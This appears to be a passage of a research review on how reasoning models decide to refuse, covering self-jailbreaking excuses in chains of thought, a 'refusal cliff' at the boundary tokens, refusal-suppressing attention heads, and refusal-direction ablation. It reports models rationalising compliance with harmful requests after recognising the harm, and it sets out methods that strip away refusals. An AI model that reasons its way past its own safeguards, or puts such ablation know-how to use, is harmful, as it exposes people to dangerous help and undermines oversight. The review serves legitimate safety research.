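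The researchers then tested the effect of the excuses, using 102 hand-labelled chains. For each excuse, they kept everything before it the same and had the model rewrite the sentence until it was no longer an excuse. They tracked two directions in the activations, one for compliance and one for the request's perceived harmfulness. The excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences barely changed either score.

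This shows that the excuse itself shifts the model's internal state, but not that it changes the answer. A second experiment comes closer to showing that. When the researchers pushed the activations back towards perceived harm just after an excuse, the model refused more often, and stronger pushes increased refusals further. The answer could therefore still change at that point in the reasoning. However, the model may already have been leaning towards compliance, because its compliance score at the last token of the prompt was much higher than that of the chat model it came from.

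Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, used 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial requests. They split each chain into three parts, covering risk identification, risk analysis and the decision on how to respond. Nearly 80% of the harmful answers they analysed, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1, followed a chain that had identified the risk. They count all these cases as self-jailbreaking, whereas Yong and Bach require an explicit excuse, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' figures.

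In 57% to 59% of cases, the model decided that a warning or disclaimer would make the answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent. Faulty logic accounted for the rest.

Mao and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off:

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
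| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

The direction of the effect matches the finding by Ri and colleagues that Qwen3-8B complied more with reasoning than without. But its size is hard to reconcile with the claim that self-jailbreaking is the main cause of harmful answers. If reasoning had produced nearly 80% of them, turning it off should have removed most of them, but it removed between 9% and 26%.

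This has at least two possible explanations. Much of the self-persuasion may justify an answer that the model would have given anyway, as the prompt account predicts. Or the reasoning may cause many harmful answers and prevent many others, so that the totals show only the difference. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to know how the outcome changed for each prompt, because the totals are consistent with both.

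Self-jailbreaking is evidence against a strong late safety check in these models. The reasoning identified the request as harmful but then concluded that the model should help, and the answer followed that conclusion. A late check that reapplied the initial judgement would have led to a refusal.

### Did anything override the plan?

A leak, where the reasoning is unsafe but the model refuses, does not necessarily show that an independent check caused the refusal. Li and colleagues scored what the reasoning contains, and a chain can contain harmful material and still end in a decision to refuse.

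In the main example of a leak, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B how to poison someone's food. The reasoning went through harmful practical details before deciding to refuse, and the answer refused. The reasoning and the answer get opposite safety scores, even though both decided to refuse.

The other two leaks the researchers print look similar. In one, a distilled model considered how someone might carry out a kidnapping, then noted the legal and ethical problems, and its answer raised the same problems. In the other, a model asked about injuring a child planned to explain why this is illegal and to suggest a harmless simulation with props, and its answer did both. None of the three leaks shows a plan to comply followed by a refusal, though we can't infer from three selected examples how often that happens.

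Escapes can mislead in the same way. When GLM-Z1-9B was asked for recipes that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2, it planned a list with a category for combat items, and its answer then gave instructions for real weapons. The reasoning scored as safe because it lacked the details, but the model had already planned to answer, and the answer stage only filled in that plan. A self-jailbreaking chain containing only excuses could score as safe for the same reason.

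Sometimes the reasoning and the answer only appear to disagree because the reasoning sounds cautious. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) designed the defence in *Safety Context Injection* partly to close what they call an "apparent thinking-output gap", in which a model seems cautious while reasoning but still gives an unsafe answer. The models that Mao and colleagues studied often did this by deciding to answer with a warning attached, so their reasoning sounded cautious throughout but never included a decision to refuse.

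A model that Yong and Bach retrained with a small amount of safety reasoning is a stronger candidate for an override. With as few as 50 examples, it refused over 95% of the harmful requests in their tests, yet about 37% of its safe responses still followed a chain that contained self-jailbreaking. Self-jailbreaking gives the model an excuse to comply, so something must have countered it in these cases. That may have been a late check, or the model may have rejected the excuse later in the chain. Yong and Bach think the training made the model less compliant in general, which would not require a separate check.

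A reader has to see how the chain ends to tell an override from an ordinary refusal. Suppose the chain in the phishing example has sketched a convincing message to the bank's customers. If it then ends with a decision to decline, a refusal carries out the plan. If it ends with the conclusion that the email is fine because the user trains bank staff, a refusal overrides the plan. If it ends with the question still open, the decision is left to the answer stage, and there is no plan to override. This last case may be common in experiments that limit the length of reasoning, such as Yong and Bach's, which fixed it at 500 tokens.

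If a model refuses after writing a plan to comply, that one refusal could be chance. Stronger evidence would be that nearly all answers sampled from the same finished chain of thought are refusals. Even then, the model's internal plan may differ from the written one.

### What the judges measure

All of these counts depend on language models as judges. Li and colleagues used the same judges and scale for both the reasoning and the answers, which makes their comparison fairer than most. They also checked the judges against three people on 80 samples, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect. Kappa between the judges and the people on whether a text was unsafe was 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for answers. The people agreed with one another less, at 0.62 and 0.68.

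The judges are therefore about as reliable as a person, and reasoning is somewhat harder to score for both. But the 80 samples were balanced across the types of failure, whereas leaks are very rare in the full data. If the judges wrongly flagged one harmless chain in 2,000, that would produce a leak rate of 0.05%, nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's recorded rate. For the safest models, most of the recorded leaks could be errors.

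A safe score doesn't always mean the model refused. In a separate experiment that altered a model's activations, Li and colleagues noticed that a judge could rate repetitive or off-topic text as safe because it contained nothing harmful.

The three studies also used different thresholds for harm. Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful from a score of 2 out of 5, which on their scale means a mostly unhelpful reply with one useful detail. Li and colleagues required a 4 on theirs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful answers to at least 60% of Yong and Bach's prompts and 18% of Li and colleagues' held-out prompts. Li and colleagues included ordinary user queries, which explains some of that gap. Because the prompts and thresholds differ, the rates can't be compared directly.

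Mao and colleagues used Llama Guard to judge whether the answer was harmful and a general-purpose Qwen model to judge whether the reasoning had identified the risk. The number of self-jailbreaks therefore depends on both standards, and a looser standard for what counts as identifying the risk would raise it. When the researchers checked the judges against two human experts, the labels correlated at 0.83 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match.

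Their three-part split of the chain comes closest to what we would need to find overrides, because one part contains the model's plan for responding. Gemini 3 Pro and the two experts each judged the splits to be just over 90% accurate. Most of the remaining disagreements were about where the risk analysis ends and the response plan begins, which is where the model decides whether to help or refuse.

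## What happens inside the model where the reasoning ends and the answer begins?

Judges can count how often a model's reasoning and answer disagree, but the text does not show why. Yin and colleagues looked for a cause in the activations at the boundary tokens, between the end of the chain of thought and the start of the answer. In poorly aligned models, they found an abrupt change there, which they call the refusal cliff. This is the most direct evidence so far that a distinct mechanism acts between planning and answering, although it suppresses refusal instead of enforcing it.

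### How the refusal score changes

The researchers studied ten reasoning models. Five, including QwQ, Phi-4-Reasoning and a thinking version of Qwen3, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The other five were distilled models in the DeepSeek-R1 family, two of which had further safety training.

To train their probe, they fed each model complete sequences of a request, a chain of thought and the boundary tokens, and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token. The refusals were responses to plainly harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. A response counted as a refusal if its first 32 tokens included a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The other class consisted of harmless conversations with helpful answers from the UltraChat dataset.

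They then ran the probe on every token from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning, and rescaled the token positions to run from 0 to 100 because chains differ in length. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score on harmful requests rose gradually, levelled off and then fell sharply at the boundary tokens. The plateau was about as high as in better-aligned models, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. Phi and Qwen3 showed little or no drop.

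Yin and colleagues conclude that for most of their reasoning, the poorly aligned models intend to refuse, but something suppresses this intention at the end.

### Recognising harm or intending to refuse?

That conclusion depends on what the probe detects. Its training data contained harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, but no harmful requests that it answered. A probe trained this way cannot distinguish recognising harm from intending to refuse, because the two always occur together in that data.

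A simplified model shows the problem. Let a be 1 if the activations register a harmful request and 0 if they don't, and let r be 1 if the model intends to refuse and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the probe computes

score = σ(p·a + q·r − 4)

In the training data, every refusal has a = r = 1 and every ordinary conversation has a = r = 0, so any p and q that add up to 8 work equally well. They give refusals a score of σ(4), or 0.98, and ordinary conversations a score of σ(−4), or 0.02. The probe could detect only harm (p = 8, q = 0), only the intention to refuse (p = 0, q = 8), or any mix of the two.

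Suppose training settles on p = 6 and q = 2. A model that recognises harm but does not intend to refuse would score σ(2), or 0.88, throughout its reasoning. If its activations stopped registering harm at the boundary tokens, as the model began its answer, the score would drop to 0.02. The curve would show a plateau and a cliff even though the model never intended to refuse.

The probe's high accuracy doesn't rule this out and may even be a warning sign. The researchers give 256 as both the number of training examples and the batch size, the number of examples a probe sees before each adjustment. If both figures are right, five passes through the data adjusted the probe only five times. A probe that exceeds 95% accuracy so quickly is probably separating groups that differ in an obvious way, as criminal requests and everyday conversation do. The probe also did well on JailbreakBench, a different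 collection of harmful requests. That test would help only if the model answered many of the requests, and the researchers don't report results for the ones it answered.

The researchers trained the probe only on the final boundary token, so its scores in the middle of the reasoning are extrapolations to a different kind of token. The scores at the bottom of the cliff are therefore more trustworthy than those on the plateau before it.

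Other work gives reasons to read the plateau as recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that chat models encode harmfulness and refusal in separate directions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, infers from this that a model may still register a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. In the six cases where the medical model from *What the model knows but does not say* registered safety concerns but complied, neither its activations nor its answers showed a refusal forming.

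The written reasoning supports the same conclusion. If poorly aligned models held an intention to refuse until the boundary tokens, their harmful answers should often follow safe reasoning. Li and colleagues found very few such cases in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models with a cliff. If it produced them at the rate they measured across their full collection, about 16 of its 360 unsafe answers on the held-out prompts followed safe reasoning. Most of the others followed reasoning that already contained serious harm. The activations could still encode an intention to refuse while the text discusses how to do harm, but a simpler explanation is that the model recognises the harm and carries on.

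### Comparison with outcomes that really differed

Ri and colleagues avoided this flaw because their data included harmful requests that the models answered. Their separation measure, J, follows a U-shaped curve, which at first looks like the opposite of a plateau followed by a cliff.

The refusal score, however, measures how strongly the activations resemble those of a refusal, while J measures how far apart the refused and answered prompts are. Suppose that halfway through the reasoning, the harmful prompts a model will refuse score 0.90 on average and those it will answer score 0.85. Both groups are on a high plateau and are hard to tell apart. If the refused group then rises to 0.95 at the end and the answered group drops to 0.10, the answered group's score shows a cliff and J jumps.

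If this is what happens, both findings are correct, but the plateau would be high for any harmful request, whether or not the model later refuses. It would therefore be of little use for predicting what the model will do, which is another reason to doubt that it measures an intention.

The match isn't exact. Ri and colleagues took their last reading at the final token of the reasoning, just before the boundary tokens, so some of the separation returns before the cliff begins. The outcome was also partly predictable from the first reasoning token. These models therefore can't be making the whole decision at the boundary tokens.

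### Tracing the drop to attention heads

Yin and colleagues next looked for the components that cause the drop. The attention step in each layer has many attention heads that work in parallel. Each head draws information from certain earlier tokens and writes a result into the residual stream. The boundary tokens are the same for every request, so information specific to a request can reach them only through attention. The researchers therefore expected to find certain heads bringing in information that lowers the refusal score.

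They estimated each head's effect in three steps. They took the head's output at the token where the cliff occurs. They then converted it into the form in which the layer adds it to the residual stream, with the outputs of all other heads in that layer set to zero. Finally, they passed this isolated contribution, Δh, to the probe:

s = w · Δh + b

The analysis leaves out σ to make the contributions easier to compare. The residual stream is a sum, so the probe's total before σ is also a sum, with one term for each thing the model has added to the stream.

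For example, suppose that everything except three heads sums to 4, which gives a refusal score of 0.98. If each head contributes −2, the total becomes −2 and the score falls to 0.12. A few heads can cause a steep drop partly because σ is steepest in the middle of its range.

Most heads had little effect on refusal. A small share, scattered across the deeper layers, pushed strongly against it, and the researchers call these *refusal suppression heads*. Others pushed towards refusal.

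The scores leave out indirect effects. A head in an early layer may write something that the probe doesn't detect but that changes what a later head does, and the method would attribute the whole effect to the later head. The method also scores each head only where the cliff occurs. A head that pushes against refusal at every token would get the same low score as one that acts only at the boundary, but only the second could explain why the refusal score drops there.

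### Removing the heads

The scores come from the probe and inherit its ambiguity, so the best evidence comes from an experiment that measured what the models actually wrote. The researchers multiplied the output of the chosen heads by a factor γ:

O = γ · A · V

A holds the weights for how much each token draws from the others, V holds the information it draws, and γ = 0 removes the head's contribution completely. The result was also rescaled to its usual size so that the model would not start producing nonsense.

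Removing about 3% of the heads reduced the harmful-compliance rate to below 10% on both JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak. For comparison, the two main distilled models answered between 19% and 38% of the harmful requests in these collections when left alone. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 1,024 attention heads, so 3% would be about 30. (The abstract could be read as 3% of the suppression heads, but the researchers use the percentages to decide which heads count as suppression heads, which suggests a share of all heads.)

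Removing 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but this is much weaker evidence. The researchers chose those heads because they lowered the score, so removing them would raise it almost automatically, whether or not the model's behaviour changed.

The drop in harmful compliance is real evidence that these heads matter, but there are several problems with treating them as a mechanism that switches refusal off at the boundary:

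- The factor γ applies at every token, so the intervention also changed how the heads worked while the model was reasoning. The model may have refused more often because it reasoned differently.
- The researchers report no comparison with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads, which would show how much of the effect comes from general damage.
- They measured harmful compliance with Llama Guard 4, which could count garbled answers as safe. The researchers themselves warn that removing many heads may make generation collapse, and they limited the test on answers to 1% and 3% for that reason.
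- They don't report how often the altered models refused harmless requests.

They also acknowledge that the rest of a model can compensate for missing heads, and that one head's output may serve several tasks. Their analysis mostly leaves out the feed-forward networks, which could also contribute to the drop.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) makes general damage a less likely explanation. It searched for attention heads whose removal made models less likely to comply with jailbreaks. Removing carefully selected heads reduced harmful compliance and mostly preserved behaviour on harmless requests, while only weakening them had small and inconsistent effects. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Backfires*, also link certain attention heads to misalignment that appears when a model's reasoning becomes stronger.

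There is also evidence against a small set of decisive heads. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) used activation patching on pairs of prompts, one refused and one answered, copying one head's output at a time from the answered prompt into the refused one. Even the most influential heads changed only 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests, and none of the 15 heads tested changed any of 10 refusals of harmful ones. The study suggests that refusal depends on components spread across many layers. Removing 30 heads together could still have an effect that no single head has, so the results are compatible, but they make it unlikely that a model contains one simple switch for refusal.

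### Stopping the reasoning early

The boundary tokens alone do not seem to explain the cliff, because its size also depends on how much reasoning comes before them. Yin and colleagues cut the chain of thought short in the two main distilled models and inserted the closing tokens, so that the models had to answer at once. With less reasoning, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

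The content of the reasoning therefore affects how far the score falls. One explanation is that a longer chain gives the suppression heads more material to draw on. Another is self-jailbreaking of the kind Yong and Bach describe. A longer chain offers more chances for it, and cutting the chain short may remove the model's justification for complying. In that case the model decides to comply during planning, and the cliff is where the probe first detects that decision.

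Yang and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the two models in the cutting experiment. They pushed the model's activations away from refusal in cases where it would normally refuse. With the original chain of thought, 39% of the refusals turned into compliance. Without it, 70% did, so the chain was helping to keep the refusal in place.

The two experiments selected different cases. Yang and colleagues started from refusals, so the chains of thought they removed had ended in refusal and probably contained reasons for it. Yin and colleagues started from harmful requests in general, many of which the model would have answered. A chain of thought seems to reinforce the outcome it is leading to in most cases. If so, the boundary tokens pass on much of what the planning has produced.

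### Repairing models with a few examples

The researchers also used the cliff to choose data for safety training. Their reasoning was that a model which already recognises harm may need only a little training to act on it. They gave each training example a misalignment score:

MS = I − I′

MS is the drop from I, the refusal score on the plateau, to I′, the score at the end of the reasoning. An example that falls from 0.90 to 0.20 has an MS of 0.70. They ranked about 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set by MS and fine-tuned the models on the 700 with the largest drops. The alternatives were to train on all the examples, on those that keyword rules flagged as unsafe, or on those that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe.

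| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, Llama-8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak, Llama-8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All | about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Chosen by keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Chosen by Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

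The percentages are harmful-compliance rates for the two distilled DeepSeek models. The 700 examples are 1.75% of the data, so the abstract's figure of 1.7% is right. The introduction's figure of 1.3% is wrong, since it would mean 520 examples. The introduction also gives the rates as below 5%, but they range from 3% to 6% in the table.

Training on 700 examples removed most of the harmful compliance and reduced general ability only slightly. On MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell from 42.7% to 41.7% in the Llama-based model and from 45.4% to 44.7% in the Qwen-based one. Training on the full set lowered accuracy by 2.0 and 2.5 points, respectively.

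The experiment doesn't show that the cliff was a good way to choose the examples, because the table has no row for 700 examples chosen at random. Since Yong and Bach needed only 50 examples to repair a model, almost any 700 might have worked. The results don't include refusals of harmless requests, which safety training often increases. The researchers also don't report whether the cliff disappeared after training. Its disappearance would support their explanation. If refusals returned while the cliff remained, the cliff could not be the cause of the harmful answers.

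### Similar effects elsewhere

No independent group appears to have repeated the full experiment, but related effects occur at other points where the text's format determines what comes next.

*First Token Matters* found a preference for opening words such as "Okay" in the late layers at the start of the reasoning. This preference appeared before both refusals and harmful answers, so it did not indicate which the model would give.

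*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. On open-ended questions, the refusal signal built up gradually through the layers. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer letter suddenly in the middle layers. The pattern was the same in all three subjects, even though the models' refusal rates on open-ended questions differed greatly between subjects, so it probably came from the format and not the topic.

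The boundary tokens may work in a similar way. In most reasoning data, a worked solution follows the chain of thought, so a model trained mainly on such data may learn that a helpful answer always comes next. The refusal cliff would then occur because the model applies this learned pattern to harmful requests too. This would fit the well-aligned models, which have also seen refusals in that position and show little or no cliff. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

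Work on chat models suggests that measuring at a single token position can mislead. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) used activation patching to restore refusals in two 3-billion-parameter models. When only one to three tokens were patched, patching around the token where the refusal signal sets in worked much better than patching around the final token. In one comparison, the peak refusal rates were over 60% and about 30%, respectively. With a six-token window, patching around the final token did slightly better, because the wider window also covered some of the earlier signal. A probe at the last position may therefore detect a signal whose causes lie several tokens earlier.

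The evidence is thinnest for mixture-of-experts models. The distilled models in the cliff study are all dense. The Qwen3 family includes both dense and mixture-of-experts models, but Yin and colleagues don't specify which they used, and their analysis of heads would have missed the router and the experts in either case. Ri and colleagues included a mixture-of-experts model, GPT-OSS-20B, and its refused and answered prompts also drew further apart towards the end of the reasoning. The outcome therefore became easier to read, but this doesn't show whether the model has a cliff or suppression heads.

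### A mechanism that works in the wrong direction

The ablation results make it plausible that some components can weaken refusal without a matching change in the model's recognition of harm. That would separate recognising harm from refusing, as in chat models, but would not separate planning from safety behaviour.

With a late check, the refusal score would instead be low during reasoning that was heading for compliance, then rise at the boundary tokens, and the model would refuse. The final rise in some well-aligned models doesn't fit this pattern, because their plateaus are already high. The heads that push towards refusal are the obvious candidates for such a check. Yin and colleagues mapped these heads but report ablations only for the heads that push against refusal, so we don't know whether ablating the heads that promote refusal would stop a model's late refusals, or whether it would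 also change the model's reasoning.

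## Can refusal be changed without harming the ability to reason?

Yin and colleagues changed refusal by removing attention heads. Researchers more often remove a direction from the residual stream, which tests more directly whether safety behaviour and planning have separate causes. If they do, removing the refusal direction should make a reasoning model answer harmful requests while leaving it just as good at hard maths problems.

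### One direction in chat models

In models without a planning stage, the test came out almost that cleanly. In 2024, a team that included one of Yamaguchi's later co-authors studied 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded activations for a small set of harmful requests and a small set of harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

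r = m_harmful − m_harmless

The two m's are average residual-stream vectors, and the refusal direction r is their difference, known as a difference of means. Most of what varies from one request to the next, such as length, roughly cancels out in the averages, so r mainly contains the systematic differences between the two sets.

When the team removed the part of the activations along r, the models largely stopped refusing and lost almost none of their general ability. Adding r made the models refuse even harmless requests.

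Like Yin and colleagues' probe, though, the subtraction can't distinguish recognising harm from being about to refuse, so the direction may reflect both.

### The same test on reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran this test on their four reasoning models. They compared requests that a model nearly always refused with ones it nearly always answered, all from the same collections of harmful and borderline prompts. This makes it less likely that the direction merely reflects how harmful a request is, although the refused requests were probably still more blatantly harmful.

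They estimated two directions for each model. One came from the fixed tokens between the prompt and the reasoning, when the model has read the request but not yet written a plan. The other came from the chain of thought. They removed one direction at a time and tested the models on 487 held-out prompts. The table shows the share that each model refused.

| Model | Unaltered | Without the pre-reasoning direction | Without the chain-of-thought direction |
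|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Removing either direction sharply reduced refusals in all four models, but the effect was less dependable than the table suggests. A prompt seems to count as refused only if its answers averaged below 0.4 on the judge's scale from 0 to 1. If a model refused a prompt half the time and complied fully the other half, the answers would average 0.5 and the prompt would not count as refused.

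The researchers also looked at 24 held-out prompts that all four unaltered models refused. After the removal, average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction, and four of the eight averages were between 0.49 and 0.61. They conclude that the technique is less reliable on reasoning models than on chat models.

Some of those middling averages reflect unfinished generations more than refusals. Removing the pre-reasoning direction from GPT-OSS-20B raised the share of unfinished generations on these prompts from 2.4% to 40%. Some chains of thought looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. The researchers scored unfinished generations as 0, and the overall average was 0.56, so the 60% that finished must have averaged about 0.94. The model had almost stopped refusing, but it had also become less able to complete a chain of thought.

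The losses extended to harmless problems. The researchers tested each model on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (varied reasoning puzzles). Performance fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms (a drop from solving 60% of problems to solving 48% is a 20% loss). Individual results are noisy. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a model that solves 15 of them would show a 13% loss if it missed just two more. But noise alone is unlikely to explain so many declines.

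The removal also changed what the models wrote while planning. In one published example, the unaltered GPT-OSS-20B noted that its policy disallowed a request about illegal drugs, and refused. The altered model looked for innocent explanations in its chain of thought, including that the user might be a scientist, and complied. The intervention acted on the chain of thought as well as the answer, so the altered model may have complied because it planned differently. This is some evidence against a late check that works independently of the plan, because such a check should still have caused a refusal unless the removal disabled it too.

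### What the damage means

If the direction affected only refusal, removing it while a model solves an equation should not hurt the model's performance. The losses therefore mean that something along the direction also helps the model reason. Refusal and reasoning may share part of the model, or the researchers' estimate of the refusal direction may have pointed partly at something else.

A simplified model shows what a bad estimate would do. Suppose a model keeps refusal in a direction u and something it needs for reasoning in a direction v, at right angles to u, so that the two are perfectly separate. The researchers' estimate is slightly off:

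r = 0.8u + 0.6v

Removing r from a vector x leaves x − (x · r)r. Removing it from the refusal direction u leaves 0.36u − 0.48v, so 36% of the refusal signal remains. Removing it from the reasoning direction v leaves 0.64v − 0.48u, so 36% of the reasoning signal is lost. Even in a model that separates refusal and reasoning perfectly, a poor estimate of the refusal direction would make the removal unreliable and damage reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found both problems.

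The direction they used for the benchmark tests may capture more than refusal, because they estimated it from the chain of thought. A chain that ends in compliance usually works out the content of an answer, while a chain that ends in refusal may do little more than name the policy that the request breaks, as GPT-OSS-20B's do in the published examples. The difference between the averages would then partly reflect whether the model was solving a problem. Removing the direction could easily disturb a model's work on a maths problem, whether or not it also affects refusal.

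The two directions they found for each model also generally had a low cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The researchers take this to mean that several directions contribute to refusal. Noise in the estimates could also lower the similarity, but neither direction can be mostly noise, because removing either one reduced refusals.

Studies of chat models also suggest that refusal involves several directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusing to help with a crime, declining a request that the model can't carry out, and asking for missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, a chat model from Google, typical similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.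 Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were ambiguous or beyond their abilities. A single direction estimated from safety refusals therefore misses some of what makes a model decline, even in models where refusal looked simple.

Another explanation is that removing any direction does some harm that only shows up when the model has to reason at length. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), a study of whether models notice text inserted at the start of their answers, removed the refusal direction from six models and, as a control, removed a random direction instead. It tested them on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Removing the refusal direction lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 74.7% to 72.6%, the largest change in the study's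 MMLU results. In the other five models, neither removal changed the score by more than 0.7 points.

One of the six was Qwen3-8B, which scored 69.4% on MMLU before the removal and 70.1% after it. The same model did worse on at least one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' three benchmarks. Both the directions and the tests differed, and the MMLU test allowed only four tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete about 74% of 30-step solutions without a mistake. If the removal lowers that rate to 98%, it will complete only about 55%, a relative loss of 26%. A test that needed only one step would show a drop of about one point.

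Without a random-direction control on the long benchmarks, we can't tell how much of the 5% to 30% is specific to refusal. The result weakens the case for clean separation, but it doesn't establish that refusal and reasoning share a mechanism.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Refusal is difficult to change without harming reasoning partly because it involves several steps. The model has to recognise that a request is harmful, decide not to help, and then word the refusal. Researchers have had more success separating these steps from one another than from reasoning.

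The clearest test comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that three chat models grouped requests by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and by refusal at the last of the fixed tokens after it. To separate the two, they compared each model's mistakes with two clusters, one of harmful requests it had refused and one of harmless requests it had answered. Harmful requests that the model had answered mostly fell in the refused cluster at the end of the instruction, but in the answered cluster at the last fixed token. Harmless requests that it had refused showed the reverse pattern.

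Removing the fixed tokens also reduced refusals. The three models refused 59% to 85% of a set of harmful requests without the tokens, compared with 96% to 100% with them. These tokens contain nothing about the request, so they seem to be where the models turn what they have read into a refusal.

The researchers used the two positions to estimate a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Pushing Llama 3's activations along either direction made it refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of the time for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. Refusal rates alone therefore couldn't show that the directions represent different things, so the researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and tending to refuse would lead to different replies.

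That is why they asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. On harmless requests, only pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No". On harmful requests, pushing against the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but pushing against the refusal direction did not.

Pushing against the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to make the models say "Certainly", wrongly confirming that the requests could do harm. This would be unexpected if the direction represented only a decision to withhold help. It looks more like a preference for negative over affirmative words. The test separates recognising harm from refusing, but leaves open whether the refusal direction represents the decision to refuse or mostly its wording.

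*HARC* (2026), a study of how to strengthen refusal, also found that the harm and refusal directions are separate in some layers of models from five families. It proposes tying the two together, because a jailbreak may be able to suppress the refusal direction while the model still represents the request as harmful.

### Does the split hold in reasoning models?

There is less evidence for reasoning models, but it mostly agrees. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS. Harmful and harmless requests were also easy to distinguish in the model's activations, where their averages were about five standard deviations apart. But the study doesn't support a single account of how recognition leads to refusal. Refusal depended specifically on harm in two of the four models, and only one of those results was causal.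 It depended on broader moral content in the third model, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

Timing matters more for the question of planning, and *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measured it in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with reasoning switched on. Probes could detect harmfulness in the activations throughout the chain of thought, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. But the feed-forward networks wrote a strong refusal signal into the residual stream only at the start of the answer.

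A late check would produce this timing, but so would a model that decides to refuse in its chain of thought and starts composing the refusal when the answer begins. The result makes it more plausible that the plateau of high refusal scores Yin and colleagues found during the reasoning reflected recognition of harm, because harmfulness stays detectable while the refusal signal is still weak.

### Fourteen refusals and six failures

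The refusal experiment in *What the model knows but does not say* shows in the most detail when a model recognises harm and when it refuses. The researchers used Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model from Google, for clinical tasks without a chain of thought. They gave it 20 harmless clinical questions and 20 unsafe requests, for example to fabricate trial data or withhold information from a patient. It refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with six.

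A second model then translated the activations at each token into words, and a judge labelled each translation as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal. Safety concerns usually appeared while the first model was still reading, but explicit refusals appeared that early in only 5 of the 14 refused cases.

The six failures are the most informative cases because the same concern appeared in them, but the model did not refuse. Recognising harm was evidently not enough. The researchers conclude that the model commits to refusing only when it starts to generate.

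The data don't fully support that conclusion. The researchers sorted the requests by whether the model's answer refused, so refusal language was almost guaranteed in the refused group's answers. The evidence about commitment has to come from the reading stage, where the researchers found no significant difference in refusal language between the refused and failed groups (p = 0.26). That p-value would result from early refusal language in 5 of 14 refused requests and 0 of 6 failed ones. With so few cases, the test could easily miss a real early difference.

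The researchers acknowledge that the translations may also contain the translating model's own knowledge. The translations came from only one depth in the network, so they would miss a decision represented elsewhere. The 20 unsafe requests were overt, so the experiment can't show how soon concern would appear for a disguised request.

In a reasoning model, a chain of thought would come between the concern and the refusal, giving the model more opportunity either to turn the concern into a refusal or to reason its way out of refusing.

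### Which abilities come apart?

Recognising harm and deciding to refuse seem the easiest to separate. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal measure of harmfulness barely changed, even though they began to comply. A detector built on that measure flagged 75% of the persuasion-based jailbreaks that succeeded on Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 18%. But the detector flagged only 42% of those that succeeded on Llama 2, so in many cases persuasion had changed the model's internal measure of harmfulness as well as its response.

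Reasoning can also weaken a model's recognition of harm. The models that Yong and Bach studied could still identify harmful requests after reasoning training, but the excuses in their chains of thought lowered the internal harmfulness score. A reasoning model may therefore still recognize harm after training that weakens refusal, but its plan can weaken that recognition.

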